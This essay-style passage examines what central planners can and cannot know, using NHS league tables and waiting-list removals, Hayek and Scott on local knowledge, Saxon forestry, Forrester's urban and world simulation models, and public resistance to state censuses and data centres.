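England abolished star ratings after 2005 and brought back a very similar system twenty years later. Since September 2025 it has ranked every NHS trust each quarter, and the most recent tables date from 10 September 2026. Under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*, officials place each trust in one of four segments, then rank the trusts within each segment by their average score across many measures. The best trusts may get more freedom, while those with persistently poor results can expect intervention. The tables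 are public, easy to read and updated regularly, so they have the features Bevan and Hamblin consider necessary for a strong effect.

A trust's average score can hide large differences between its results on individual measures. NHS England gives the example of a trust in the top segment whose results varied so much that its true rank could be anywhere between 3rd and 90th. The King's Fund, a health think tank, adds that one trust may run many hospitals (Manchester's runs ten), so a high rank doesn't guarantee a short wait at the nearest one. Thea Stein, chief executive of the Nuffield Trust think tank, notes in its *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) that the rankings can't include many clinical outcomes. *Snakes and ladders* (2026), from TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, reports that in November 2026 the Health Foundation, a charity, identified five problems with the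 tables and called for a simpler and more consistent method.

It is too early to say how much the tables have improved care. *Investment in EDs has not cut lengthy waiting times as promised* (Wilkinson, 2026) summarises a National Audit Office review that found gradual improvement on the four-hour target in recent years. But the share of patients waiting 12 hours or more had tripled since the Covid pandemic, and more than 1.7 million people had waited that long. A threshold effect would produce this pattern, because a patient who has already waited five hours can no longer help a hospital meet a four-hour target. But full wards could also produce it, and the figures don't separate the two explanations.

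Planned treatment shows signs of a rush to meet a deadline. The NHS met its interim target of treating 65 per cent of patients within 18 weeks by March 2026. Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS 'sprint'* (2026) reports that progress stopped in April and the waiting list grew again. One month is not much evidence, but the pattern resembles English hospitals hiring extra staff for the week in which their performance was measured.

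People now disagree about what the waiting list figures mean. A health minister, Karin Smyth, told Parliament in June 2026 that 21.8 million cases had come off the list in 2025/26. Of these, 18.6 million were "completed pathways", which include both treatments and decisions that no treatment was needed. The other 3.18 million, about 15 per cent, were "unreported removals". Many have innocent explanations. NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) mentions duplicate entries and patients who transferred to another hospital. But LBC, a British radio station, reports that hospitals receive £33 for each patient they remove when checking the list. This gives them a reason to check thoroughly, but perhaps also to remove patients without enough care.

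Estimates of how much this matters seem to conflict. A Sky News analysis, carried by This is The Coast, attributes 17 per cent of the list's change of direction to the increase in these removals and 83 per cent to more clinical activity. Researchers for QualityWatch, a joint project of the Health Foundation and the Nuffield Trust, conclude that more clinical activity did not produce most of the reduction, according to HSJ, a health service magazine.

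Both figures can be right, so a minister and an opponent can each truthfully quote a different one. Sky News calculates that the list fell by 330,000 but would have fallen by only 110,000 if removals had stayed at their earlier level, so the extra removals account for two-thirds of the fall. The smaller percentage presumably compares the fall with the growth that would otherwise have continued, a difference of about 1.3 million. According to Vibe 107.6, NHS England's head of statistics replied that such removals have made up around 15 per cent of the total for decades and are lower than before the pandemic.

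Settling the matter would require knowing how many people left the list because they had been treated, how many because of an error in the records, and how many because they missed a message. Public data can't show this, according to Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*. In June 2026, an MP wrote to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees government statistics, listing 26 attempts by members of three parties to get this sort of information from ministers. Eight had received no real answer, and 14 had received a partial or general one without the data.

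## What knowledge fails to reach the centre?

Even if every manager reported honestly, a government would still lack knowledge it needed. In a bicycle factory, for example, a lathe might stand idle on Thursdays, and the best mechanic might be able to straighten a bent wheel by feel but not explain how. There might also be nobody, inside or outside the factory, who knows whether people would buy a folding bicycle.

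A better reporting system would help the centre learn about an idle lathe, which somebody could report. It would do little to convey a mechanic's skill, which is tacit knowledge, and nothing to reveal the demand for folding bicycles, which is unknown until someone makes a few and tries to sell them.

### Three problems, three remedies

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the best-known account of knowledge scattered among many people. He grants that experts may be the right people to hold scientific knowledge, but argues that an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ships are about to sail half empty. Statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, so the differences that matter for a decision disappear before the figures reach the centre.

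Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide. That person also needs some knowledge of the rest of the economy, which prices provide. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and makers of tin cans use less, though few know why. One remedy for scattered facts is therefore to send them to the centre quickly and in detail. The other is to leave the decision where the facts are and send back a summary of everything else.

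Neither remedy captures the mechanic's skill. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist stays upright without being able to state the rule for doing so, and a beginner who memorises the rule still falls off. To use such skill, a government can let skilled people decide, or have others learn by working beside them. Cybersyn's engineers did neither when they modelled factories without asking the workers. However, Carruthers (2022) argues in *Information and Markets* that information technology changes which knowledge is tacit and which is formalised, and AI may change this again.

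Trying out the folding bicycle would supply the missing knowledge. VoxEU quotes Hayek's 1968 description of competition as a "procedure for discovering facts" that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. A government can copy part of this procedure by running small trials, provided it lets some fail.

### Legibility and local skill

The American political scientist James Scott studied what happens when a government changes the world to fit its records. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he calls a society legible to the extent that the state has simplified it into something officials can read and record. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) contrasts local names, which suit people who know a place, with official names, which suit strangers. For example, people in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call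 it the Durham Road. Each name tells the people who use it where the road goes. The state calls it Route 77, which is more useful to an ambulance driver from elsewhere.

Scott's planners lack information, but Levy (2010) points out in *Letters to the Editor* that they also reshape society to make it more knowable, and often succeed well enough for their administrative purposes. This usually means losing some of what Scott calls metis, a Greek word for the practical cunning of Odysseus. Metis includes tacit skill, but also plain facts that nobody at the centre thought to ask about, such as which field floods in March.

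Scott argues that the worst disasters combine four conditions:

- The state simplifies nature and society in order to administer them.
- Its planners hold a "high-modernist" faith that experts can redesign life scientifically.
- An authoritarian government is willing to force the design on people.
- Society is too weak to resist.

Tanzania is one of his main cases, and *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999) summarises it. Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government moved five million farmers and their families into planned villages. Some ended up on poor soil, and others lived too far from their fields to protect the crops from pests. Farmers limited the damage by running away, smuggling and complying slowly.

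On this theory, English hospital targets could do harm but not cause a catastrophe, because doctors, newspapers and voters were free to object. That seems right. But Scott chose his main cases because they failed, so they can't show how often the four conditions lead to disaster.

### The German forests

Scott opens his book with officials in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony who wanted to know how much timber their forests could supply each year. One forester, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They hammered a nail of the matching colour into each tree, then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size there were. Foresters then looked up the volume of a standard tree of each size.

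A one-hectare plot with 50 large trees of 2 cubic metres each and 200 small ones of 0.5 cubic metres each would hold 200 cubic metres of wood. A similar forest of 1,000 hectares would hold about 200,000 cubic metres. If trees took 100 years to mature, the state could cut and replant 10 hectares a year indefinitely.

The count left out whatever the treasury could not sell as wood, including the leaves villagers fed to their animals, the grazing, the fruit and the resin, as well as insects, fungi and fallen branches. These omissions mattered more once foresters began to plant forests that matched their tables. They cleared the underbrush and grew Norway spruce or Scots pine in rows, with all the trees in a stand the same age.

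The first crop made a lot of money. In Scott's account, the second, about 80 years later, often did worse. Without dead wood and animals, the soil got fewer nutrients back. Trees of the same age and species fell together in storms and were vulnerable to the same pests. Scott cites an estimate that yields dropped by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters eventually put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace some of what they had cleared.

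The evidence for a general collapse is weaker than this story suggests. Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, found few proven cases anywhere of widespread decline in yield. In 1923 a researcher reported sickly second and third crops of spruce in Saxony, but much of the trouble came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. According to a review by FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem, and European forests now generally grow faster than they did 50 years earlier. This faster growth doesn't show that the old foresters were right, because Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues, in *Changes of Tree and Stand Growth*, attribute the changes in growth more to climate change and deposition from the air than to forest management.

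Evans's own data come from pine plantations in Swaziland, which foresters managed very intensively without fertiliser or improved seed. On 86 per cent of the land, the third crop had about 6 per cent more wood than the second. On another 13 per cent, where the soil was different, yields fell after the first crop and then held steady. In South Australia, the second crop of pine fell by about 30 per cent. Researchers traced this to weeds and to harvesting methods that stripped organic matter from the ground. Foresters eliminated the decline by changing their methods.

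Scott's point about pests has held up better. Bark beetles infested German conifers around 2020, after several dry years, although Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022), which introduces an article in *Science*, identifies climate change as the trigger for the dieback.

The Saxon foresters lacked two kinds of knowledge. Villagers could probably have told them which slopes were too dry or too wet for spruce. But no villager had seen a second crop of pure spruce, so nobody could have told them how it would grow. They could learn that only by growing one, which took most of a century. Experts also did much of the correcting. Foresters were warning of disease and poor soil by the 1880s, and in the 1920s the Swedish forest scientist Henrik Hesselman, who wanted the highest possible yields, argued for mixed forests and methods suited to each site.

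### What a bigger computer solves

In the 1930s Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that planners could never solve the thousands of equations that describe a balanced economy. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that they didn't need to, because they could set prices, then raise them for goods that ran short and lower them for goods that piled up.

In a 1967 essay, "The Computer and the Market", Lange said he would now simply put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, slow and prone to booms and slumps, in which every price change makes some people richer and others poorer. He also thought current prices were a poor guide to long-term investment, because investment changes the conditions that produce them. But he conceded that some problems might be too big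 for any computer, and he expected socialist countries to go on selling consumer goods through markets.

A simple calculation supports his point about speed. Suppose a country wants 100 tonnes of steel for final use. Each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for mining equipment. The 100 tonnes of steel need 50 tonnes of coal, which need 5 more tonnes of steel, which need 2.5 more tonnes of coal, and so on. The additions shrink quickly, and the totals settle at about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 tonnes of coal.

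By one estimate the Soviet economy had 10 million distinct products. Solving all the equations by the standard textbook method takes roughly the cube of that number, or 10²¹ steps, which would have kept a supercomputer of the mid-1980s busy for about 1.5 million years. But most products need few others directly. If the average is 100, and the computer follows the chain of inputs for 20 rounds as in the steel example, the job takes

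10,000,000 × 100 × 20 = 20 billion steps

The same machine could do that in about 17 minutes. The result is a plan that balances, which is easier to find than the best possible plan.

Somebody still has to give the computer the figure of half a tonne of coal. Hayek wrote in 1945 that to treat such data as known to a single mind is "to assume the problem away". In his essay, Lange answers the objection about equations but none of the three problems about knowledge.

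Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), in *Information and Economics*, answer Hayek more directly. They argue that no planner needs to know everything about an economy, because firms already record the facts in ledgers and spreadsheets. Even fleeting local facts can be shared widely. SABRE, American Airlines' computerised booking system, let travel agents routinely look up flights between almost any two cities. Computers can also compare many possible plans without moving any goods, while a market can compare them only as fast as real goods and factories can change.

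They also think Hayek overestimates how much information prices carry. If a strike makes tin more expensive, a can maker should perhaps draw on its stocks and wait. If the price rises because the ore is running out, it should redesign the can. The price might be the same in both cases, so the can maker has to know why it rose.

Modern databases are a strong reply to Hayek when it comes to facts that people can report. They can record each item's place and quality, which avoids much of the lumping that worried him. Airline seats are an unusually easy case, however, because airlines made them nearly identical and numbered them.

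Cockshott and Cottrell would handle tacit knowledge by letting each factory use local knowledge of its workers and machines. They would also send experts from efficient factories to weaker ones and have people share tips on electronic bulletin boards, a practice that commercial secrecy now discourages. These ideas are sensible, but they rely on leaving decisions with skilled people or putting those people in touch, and very little on computing power. *The Use of Contextual Knowledge in a Digital Society* likewise argues that digital platforms may still fail to gather tacit knowledge.

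Their answer is least complete for knowledge that doesn't exist yet. They would adjust production according to what sells, and they note that Christmas shoppers often discover what they want only when they see it in the shops. But a new product, such as the first folding bicycle, has no sales until somebody builds it. A faster computer wouldn't solve this, but a planned economy could reserve some labour for experiments and let inventors apply to several separate agencies, so that one sceptical official couldn't block an idea.

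### When the centre knows better

Hayek treated prices as the cure for central planning, while Scott thought big markets simplified the world much as states do. Reamer (2024) tries to reconcile these views in *Markets and Metis*. In *Scott versus Hayek*, Farrell (2010) quotes Scott's example of Chicago's grain trade, which had to sort widely varied crops into two or three grades. So even a price can depend on someone first sorting the goods into standard categories.

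DeLong calls Scott's case against markets "at best undemonstrated". He sees practical skill, which Scott calls metis, throughout modern capitalism, and notes that firms which try to eliminate it usually fail and lose business to firms that value it. Customers can leave a firm that simplifies badly, whereas Tanzanian farmers could escape the state's simplifications only by running away. DeLong also agrees with Scott that losing some metis matters little, since few people miss lighting fires with flint once they have matches.

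Local practice can also be unjust. Scott describes feudal lords who lent grain in small baskets and demanded repayment in larger ones. A standard measure removed some local custom, but it also let peasants prove they were being cheated. Experienced local practitioners can also be wrong for a very long time, as doctors were about bloodletting.

Some patterns are visible only from the centre. Suppose a birth defect normally affects 1 baby in 10,000, and a new drug makes it five times as common. A doctor who delivers 200 babies a year would see one case every ten years instead of one every fifty, and would probably suspect nothing. A national register covering 500,000 births a year would show 250 cases instead of 50. Cases can be counted on this scale only because the register reduces each birth to a few standard entries.

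The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, which stopped the disease spreading naturally in 1977, needed standard vaccines and case reports. But its staff also showed pictures of the rash in markets and schools and paid rewards to people who led them to cases. Scott would not object to this, since he accepts that the same simplifications make both welfare and persecution easier. His critics' examples therefore count more against a popular version of his argument, in which simplification is itself the mistake, than against his four conditions.

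### Missing knowledge or bad incentives?

A wrong figure can come from a manager who didn't know the truth or from one who had a reason to hide it. The direction of the errors is one clue. Suppose 20 factories estimate how much steel they will need. If their guesses are honest, independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that 18 or more are too high is about 1 in 5,000, so padding is a likely explanation when that happens. But people can also share an honest mistake. Foresters who expected the second crop to match the first could all be too optimistic without gaining anything by it.

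A better test of whether managers are withholding information is to change their incentives without changing the reporting system. If a ministry promises not to cut supplies to factories that admit to spare capacity, and spare capacity appears in the next month's reports, the managers already knew about it. If the figures stay wrong, the managers may not have known, or they may not have believed the promise.

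Local people's behaviour when nobody was checking can also show what they knew. Tanzanian farmers who fled the new villages or traded unofficially evidently knew something that the plan ignored, but officials who believed they had a monopoly on knowledge didn't listen. At the Barnaul Radio Factory, by contrast, accurate figures did reach the ministry, which cut the factory's requests anyway.

Incentives also affect how much knowledge exists. A manager who gains nothing from a cheaper method has little reason to look for one, and so may never discover it. Cockshott and Cottrell acknowledge that they say little about incentives, which leaves a large gap in their case for planning. Soviet managers knew about much of the spare capacity they hid from their ministries, and a faster computer would not have corrected the false figures they reported.

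## Can a computer model of a city or the world guide policy?

The Saxon foresters needed most of a century to find out how a second crop of spruce would grow. Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer, thought simulation could shorten such waits. In 1956 he founded system dynamics, a method of simulating stocks, flows and feedback loops over time, which Chile's CHECO simulator later used. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), he argued that government programmes often achieve nothing or do harm because social systems don't behave as people expect.

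### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the number of households in a town. Flows, such as arrivals and departures, change it. The modeller writes a rule for each flow, and the computer applies the rules at each small time step.

Suppose a town has water for 1,000 households and starts with 400. Each year it grows by half the share of the water supply still unused. With 400 households, 60 per cent is unused, so the town grows by 30 per cent. Above 1,000 households, the share is negative and people leave. In the right-hand column below, people follow the same rule but rely on household numbers that are two years old.

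| Year | Households, with current news | Households, with news two years old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 645 | 676 |
| 4 | 851 | 1,090 |
| 6 | 953 | 1,343 |
| 8 | 988 | 1,112 |
| 10 | 997 | 791 |

The town settles just below its limit when news is current, but when news is old it overshoots by a third and then shrinks, even though the water supply and people's preferences are the same. Overshooting is worse if it damages the resource. If the extra households permanently depleted a third of the supply by overpumping the wells, the town could support only 667 households afterwards.

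### A city in nine boxes

Forrester began to model cities in 1968, when MIT gave John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, the office next to his. Riots had broken out in 164 American cities by the end of 1967, as Wood (2012) recounts in *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974*, and the federal government was looking for experts on urban problems.

*Urban Dynamics* (1969) describes an imaginary city with nine main stocks in three sectors: businesses (new, mature or declining), housing (premium, worker or "underemployed") and people (managers, workers or underemployed). The underemployed include the unemployed and people in unskilled jobs. Buildings move down a category as they age. In a 250-year run described in the Harvard Crimson (1971), the city fills its land over the first 100 years. Its buildings then age, and it ends up with too much old housing and too few jobs.

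Forrester then tested remedies. Job creation, job training, financial aid and low-cost housing all made conditions worse after some short-term improvements, according to Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*. In the housing test, the city builds homes each year for 5 per cent of its underemployed residents. The homes attract more underemployed people and occupy land that new firms could have used. Taxes rise to pay for services, which discourages employers, so more people compete for fewer jobs. Forrester preferred demolishing slum housing and making room for new businesses.

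This result depends on the model's assumptions that the city has a fixed area and no suburbs, and that a shortage of land is the main limit on new firms. The model also assumes that a housing programme can make the city up to three times as attractive to underemployed people, on top of the effect of the available homes. *A Systemic Shift*, a study of Forrester's diagrams, points out that he cited no research for these relationships.

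Critics soon reran the model. In *A Simplification of Forrester's Model of an Urban Area*, Stonebraker (1972) cut its 150 equations to 81 and got comparable results for all 11 of Forrester's urban programmes. Much of the detail was therefore unnecessary for Forrester's conclusions. In *Assumptions In Forrester's Urban Dynamics Model And Their Implications*, Babcock (1972) found that the simulated city settled into a different state when he adjusted the model to fit urban data.

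Jarzynka (2006), in *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester’s Urban Dynamics*, made more specific changes to Forrester's model. She noticed that Forrester counted derelict homes as available, so his city had no shortage of cheap housing before the programme began, and building more was bound to look pointless. When she separated out the unlivable homes, a shortage appeared and fewer underemployed people came, but little else changed. She also removed the extra attraction of subsidised housing. The underemployed population fell and employment improved slightly, but the general pattern remained.

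Forrester's conclusion therefore held even without one of its most questionable assumptions. Jarzynka's evidence from Detroit is more damaging, because it is hard to explain with a model in which firms mainly lack land. The city built little public housing and cleared large sites for business, yet firms left, and by the 1990s it had about 60,000 empty lots.

The model's omission of the suburbs also matters. If one city demolishes 1,000 cheap homes, some of its poor residents may move elsewhere, which would lower its unemployment rate. If ten cities do the same, the country loses 10,000 cheap homes but has just as many poor people. A mayor might still favour demolition, but a national housing department has to account for the people who leave.

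### What Lowell did with it

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) paid about $210,000 to test the model, partly on Lowell, Massachusetts, an old mill town with 12 per cent unemployment. Alfeld gives a first-hand account in *Urban dynamics*. He directed MIT's urban programme, so he had an interest in its success, but he is frank about its failures.

Lowell's leaders liked the argument that land for jobs was precious. When a defence firm offered an empty factory for use as a cheap high school, the school board refused, to keep the site for industry. Six months later Wang, a computer company, bought the building and moved 1,000 jobs there. The council also gave existing firms incentives to expand and enforced the building code more strictly. But months before HUD signed the contract, strong protests had led councillors to reject a plan that resembled Forrester's ideas, which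 would have replaced slum housing with a highway and commercial buildings.

HUD's advisers wanted published evidence for each relationship in the model, and Forrester's team replied that the advisers were applying the standards of a different kind of modelling. The advisers were right to ask, because apart from census figures and some newspaper stories, the team had no hard data to show that its model reproduced Lowell's history. HUD did not extend the contract. Alfeld believes the model helped the town, but concedes that nobody could separate its effect from everything else happening there.

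The model was more useful where people already agreed on what they wanted. In Concord, a prosperous suburb where Forrester lived, residents wanted to stop growth. Alfeld's simple models convinced them that they could do so only by limiting housing, which would make it expensive. The town bought building plots and restricted the expansion of its utilities. Its population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500 between 1970 and 1990, while the value of a house that had cost $42,500 rose to over $300,000. The models seem to have described the trade-off correctly, but the families who could no longer afford to move to Concord had no say in the decision.

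### The world in five sectors

The Club of Rome then asked Forrester for a similar study of the whole world. He published a first model in 1971, and an MIT team led by Dennis Meadows developed it into World3, the basis of *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The book has sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*.

World3 has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, and more factories produce more of the goods needed to build factories. Land, resources and pollution set the limits, and delays slow the response to them.

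In the "standard run", population and industry grow until resources become scarce. Industry then has to spend more on obtaining them and invests less in itself and in farming, so industrial output falls, followed by food and population. When the team doubled the initial resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. The "stabilised world", where people limit births and industrial growth early enough, does not collapse.

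The team said these were scenarios, not predictions, and gave no exact date for a collapse. But it did forecast in the book that, without major changes to the present system, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, quotes this as an example of unjustified confidence.

### What happens when technology improves

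In his first attack, in 1973, the Yale economist William Nordhaus wrote that not one variable or relationship in Forrester's world model came from data or empirical studies. He also plotted birth rates against income for several countries and argued that Forrester's assumption didn't match them. Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), by a defender of the models, explains Forrester's reply that Nordhaus had plotted one equation while holding food, crowding and pollution constant, though in real countries these change along with income. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose, roughly as the data showed. This was a good answer to the objection about birth rates, but a rough match there doesn't show that the model's other equations are right.

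The dispute about technology mattered more. In 1972 Robert Boyd, then an ecologist at the University of California, Davis, added a stock of technology to Forrester's model in a note in *Science*. In his version, improving technology raised food production and reduced pollution and resource use, and the collapse disappeared. Boyd concluded that the model couldn't settle the argument because its results depended on which side's assumptions went into it, and he didn't claim that his optimistic version was correct. A group at the University of Sussex reached a similar conclusion about both world models in *Models of Doom* (1973). They found that adding steady technical progress to the sectors of the models that lacked it could postpone collapse indefinitely.

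The *Limits* team had tested better technology, but mostly as one-off improvements. Suppose the world has enough of a metal for 100 years at today's rate of use. If use grows by 3 per cent a year, the metal lasts 47 years, and doubling the supply extends that only to 66. But if output grows by 3 per cent a year while the metal needed per unit of output falls by 4 per cent, total use shrinks by just over 1 per cent a year and the original supply never runs out. The critics were therefore right to distinguish continual improvement from a single discovery, which does little to delay a shortage, as the team found.

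Nordhaus later worked out how much improvement his own simple model of the economy would need. With population growing by 1 per cent a year and resource use declining by 0.5 per cent, he calculated

drag from limited land = 0.2 × 1% = 0.2% a year

drag from resources = 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.05% a year

The multipliers, 0.2 and 0.1, reflect how much output depends on these inputs. Technology therefore has to improve by more than 0.25 per cent a year for income per person to grow, and it had historically improved by 1 to 2 per cent a year in developed countries. Under his equation, people are 27 per cent poorer after a century if there is no technical progress, and about two and a half times as rich if technology improves by 1 per cent a year.

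The defenders answered that technology costs money and takes time to spread, while pollution keeps building up. They added a technology sector to later versions of World3, and some runs still ended in decline. Nordhaus's result also depends on the assumption that labour and machines can always replace land and resources to some extent. He acknowledged that if some input is truly essential and technology doesn't reduce the need for it, even perfect markets can't prevent decline. He concluded that only evidence about substitution and technical progress could settle the question. That seems right, and it means that a government in 1972 could not have learned from either model whether to stop growth.

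### Fifty years of data

Researchers have since compared World3's projections with what happened. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 that 30 years of data fitted the standard run best, and in 2012 that this was still true. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington 2021) compared more recent data with four scenarios from a 2005 version of the model. Two scenarios fitted best, about equally well. One assumes doubled resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes very rapid technical progress, which leads to population levelling off and most of the decline coming at the end of the century.

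In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) adjusted the model to fit eight data series, such as population and food. They measured error as the typical gap between model and data divided by the average of the data. They tried many values for each of 35 of the model's parameters, kept whichever reduced the total error most, and repeated the process. The error fell by 18 per cent compared with the standard run. The new version still showed a collapse, which the researchers place between 2024 and 2030 and attribute to scarce resources.

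Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 to an impossible 102 per cent, and the delay before pollution has its effect rose from 20 to 116 years. The model's error on human welfare roughly doubled. Several of the data series are also rough substitutes. Carbon dioxide stands for all pollution, and fossil fuel use stands for all non-renewable resources. The data are therefore weakest for pollution and resources, the two possible causes of collapse.

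A model's good fit before the turning point is weak evidence about whether the turn will come. In the town example, the two versions differ by only 5 per cent in year 2, yet by year 10 one is stable and the other has lost 40 per cent of its peak population. Someone with data up to year 2 could easily pick the wrong one. World3 got the broad growth of population right decades ahead, but extending the existing trend would have done so too. Nebel and colleagues say that the model's relationships are valid only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganise their economies in a collapse.

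The fall in the United Nations' index of human development after 2019 was poor evidence of a turning point, because it coincided with the Covid pandemic and the index has since risen above its earlier level. Net Zero 2050's *Limits to Growth Update* describes a newer evaluation, which finds that the original analysis was right about the direction of change but expects the changes to come later and more gradually. If the predicted decline keeps being pushed back, the model becomes harder to refute and less useful for planning.

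### Why the models changed few decisions

Many people read about both models. Forrester's message about cities was popular with officials in the Nixon administration, according to an essay quoted in Legally Sociable's *The urban theory behind SimCity* (2019), and *A Systemic Shift* argues that Forrester's book helped turn American opinion against social housing. This influence is difficult to measure. The administration froze new housing subsidies in January 1973, while HUD was still testing the model, so the decision can't have depended on the test's result. Many conservatives also opposed such programmes for reasons unrelated to the model.

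No public body was responsible for using either model. Lowell's council could refuse to rezone a factory, but nobody can set the world's rate of investment. The *Limits* team's advice was also difficult to turn into an instruction, because its target was too uncertain for any finance ministry to plan around. The 1992 sequel to *Limits* proposed industrial output of $350 per person a year and said that this could give everyone the comforts of Europe. Nordhaus calculated that the figure was too low by a factor of 58. Dennis Meadows replied that it meant consumer goods at 1968 prices, but Nordhaus calculated that it was then still too low by a factor of 11.

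The models also contained value judgments that users could easily miss. Forrester judged a city mainly by its economic health. When a tenant lost a cheap home and moved away, that person dropped out of the model and the city's figures improved. Another analyst could have counted how many poor families had a decent place to live, and might have ranked the same policies differently. Concord's residents could at least argue about such choices, because Alfeld built small models with them and explained how they worked, whereas HUD's committee had to rely on MIT to run a large one.

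Another problem is that a model fitted to past behaviour may fail when policy changes, because people respond by changing their behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas described this in 1976, and it is now called the Lucas critique, which is closely related to Goodhart's law. Suppose builders in a city put up 100 houses a year, and the city announces a subsidy that will start next January. A model based on past data might predict 100 houses this year and 130 next year. But builders have a reason to wait for the subsidy, so they might put up 40 this year and 190 next year. The two-year total is 230 either way, but an official who looked only at the second year would think the subsidy had nearly doubled construction.

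The migrants in Forrester's model city respond to housing and jobs, but they follow the same rules for 250 simulated years, whatever the government announces and whatever they learn. More data from the past wouldn't fix this, because it would still describe how people behaved under the old policies.

Doubts about large city models spread quickly. *Urban Modeling Traditions*, a review by O’Neill, Rahmanadad and colleagues of research up to 2025, reports that many such models moved back into universities in the 1970s, while planners relied on narrower forecasts of traffic and population. Interest revived in the late 1990s with better data and faster computers. The review recommends checking models against data and involving the people who will use them. HUD's advisers and Alfeld had each wanted much the same.

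### A simulator that negotiators use

Some people trained in system dynamics later built a tool that officials did adopt. Climate Interactive, an American non-profit, developed C-ROADS with John Sterman of MIT and others in the late 2000s. The program takes each country's planned emissions and, within seconds, estimates the resulting atmospheric carbon dioxide and warming. US State Department staff used it around the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference to estimate the combined effect of countries' pledges. A related simulator, En-ROADS, which covers energy and economic policies, has been free online since 2019.

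C-ROADS is useful partly because people misjudge stocks and flows. Carbon dioxide levels keep rising as long as emissions exceed what oceans and plants absorb, but many people expect levels to fall as soon as emissions do. A negotiator can immediately see how levels would actually respond by entering a small emissions cut and then a larger one.

The tool's task is also much easier than World3's. Its users already have pledges to compare and can replace any they find unrealistic. Scientists can check its climate calculations against larger models. Most important, carbon dioxide traps the same amount of heat whatever governments announce, so the Lucas critique hardly applies to that part of the calculation. It applies much more to En-ROADS, which estimates how energy companies and their customers will react to a coal tax chosen by the user.

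## Why do people refuse to give the state their data?

Planners need facts about people, who can refuse to provide them. In the cases below, objectors often worried less about the questions than about who would see the answers and what a later government might do with them.

### The American data centre

In 1965 a committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles found that US federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers often didn't know what existed, so the committee proposed a National Data Center to preserve the data and make them available. Edgar Dunn, a consultant who reviewed the plan for the government, thought the greatest need was to link records from different files. Linked files could show, for example, whether job training raised people's incomes, but they could also produce a dossier on each trainee.

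Congress held hearings on the proposed national data centre in 1966. Kraus's *Statistical Déjà Vu* (2013) recounts that the centre's supporters couldn't explain how it would differ from a system for compiling dossiers on individuals. Congressman Cornelius Gallagher accepted that they meant well but worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". Newspapers invoked Orwell, and citizens wrote to Congress and the president. In 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until experts had worked out how to protect privacy, and nobody ever built it.

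Dunn later said that paying so little attention to privacy had been "a gigantic oversight". Carl Kaysen, who chaired a further committee on the plan, still thought the dangers too unlikely to outweigh the benefits. But data collection continued even though the centre was stopped. A Senate survey found that agencies already held more than three billion records on individuals, and that some confidentiality rules were meaningless or unenforced. Bassney and Clemens (2023) argue in *When the State Chooses Not to See* that private data collectors expanded to fill the gap.

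### The Dutch census of 1971

The Dutch census form asked for names so that officials could check the answers against the population register. Around the same time, a government committee proposed giving every resident a personal number. According to *Census forms burned in the street*, an account by the national statistics office (CBS), the journalist Martin van Amerongen reminded readers that the "well-oiled machine" of the population registry had helped the German occupiers deport Jews and conscript workers. A youth centre sold yellow stars in protest. The government promised to delete details about vulnerable groups after six months and not to prosecute the children of Jews and resistance fighters for refusing to take part.

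Almost 300,000 people, or 2.3 per cent of the population, returned no data. Most of them were not at home, and only about 23,000, or 0.2 per cent, refused. (Some histories repeat a figure of 30 per cent, which comes from West German press reports of 1983.) Officials filled most of the gaps from municipal records.

The low refusal rate did not mean people were content. *The Dutch Virtual Census 2001* (Linder, 2004) reports that pilot studies for the 1981 census suggested 25 per cent or more would not respond. The government cancelled that census, and parliament decided to withdraw the Census Act in 1991.

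### West Germany in 1983

The West German parliament approved a census in March 1982 with almost no debate about privacy. War Resisters' International made the first call for a boycott that September. It objected that a government that wouldn't reveal where its nuclear missiles were had no right to question its citizens. Few people noticed until activists in Hamburg took up the idea. By March 1983 there were about 400 boycott groups, according to *Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted* (Frohman, 2012).

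Some people had practical reasons to refuse. Local officials planned to use census answers to correct their population registers, and this could expose people who claimed to live in West Berlin to avoid military service. Munich offered census takers a bonus for finding unregistered residents and doubled it for foreigners.

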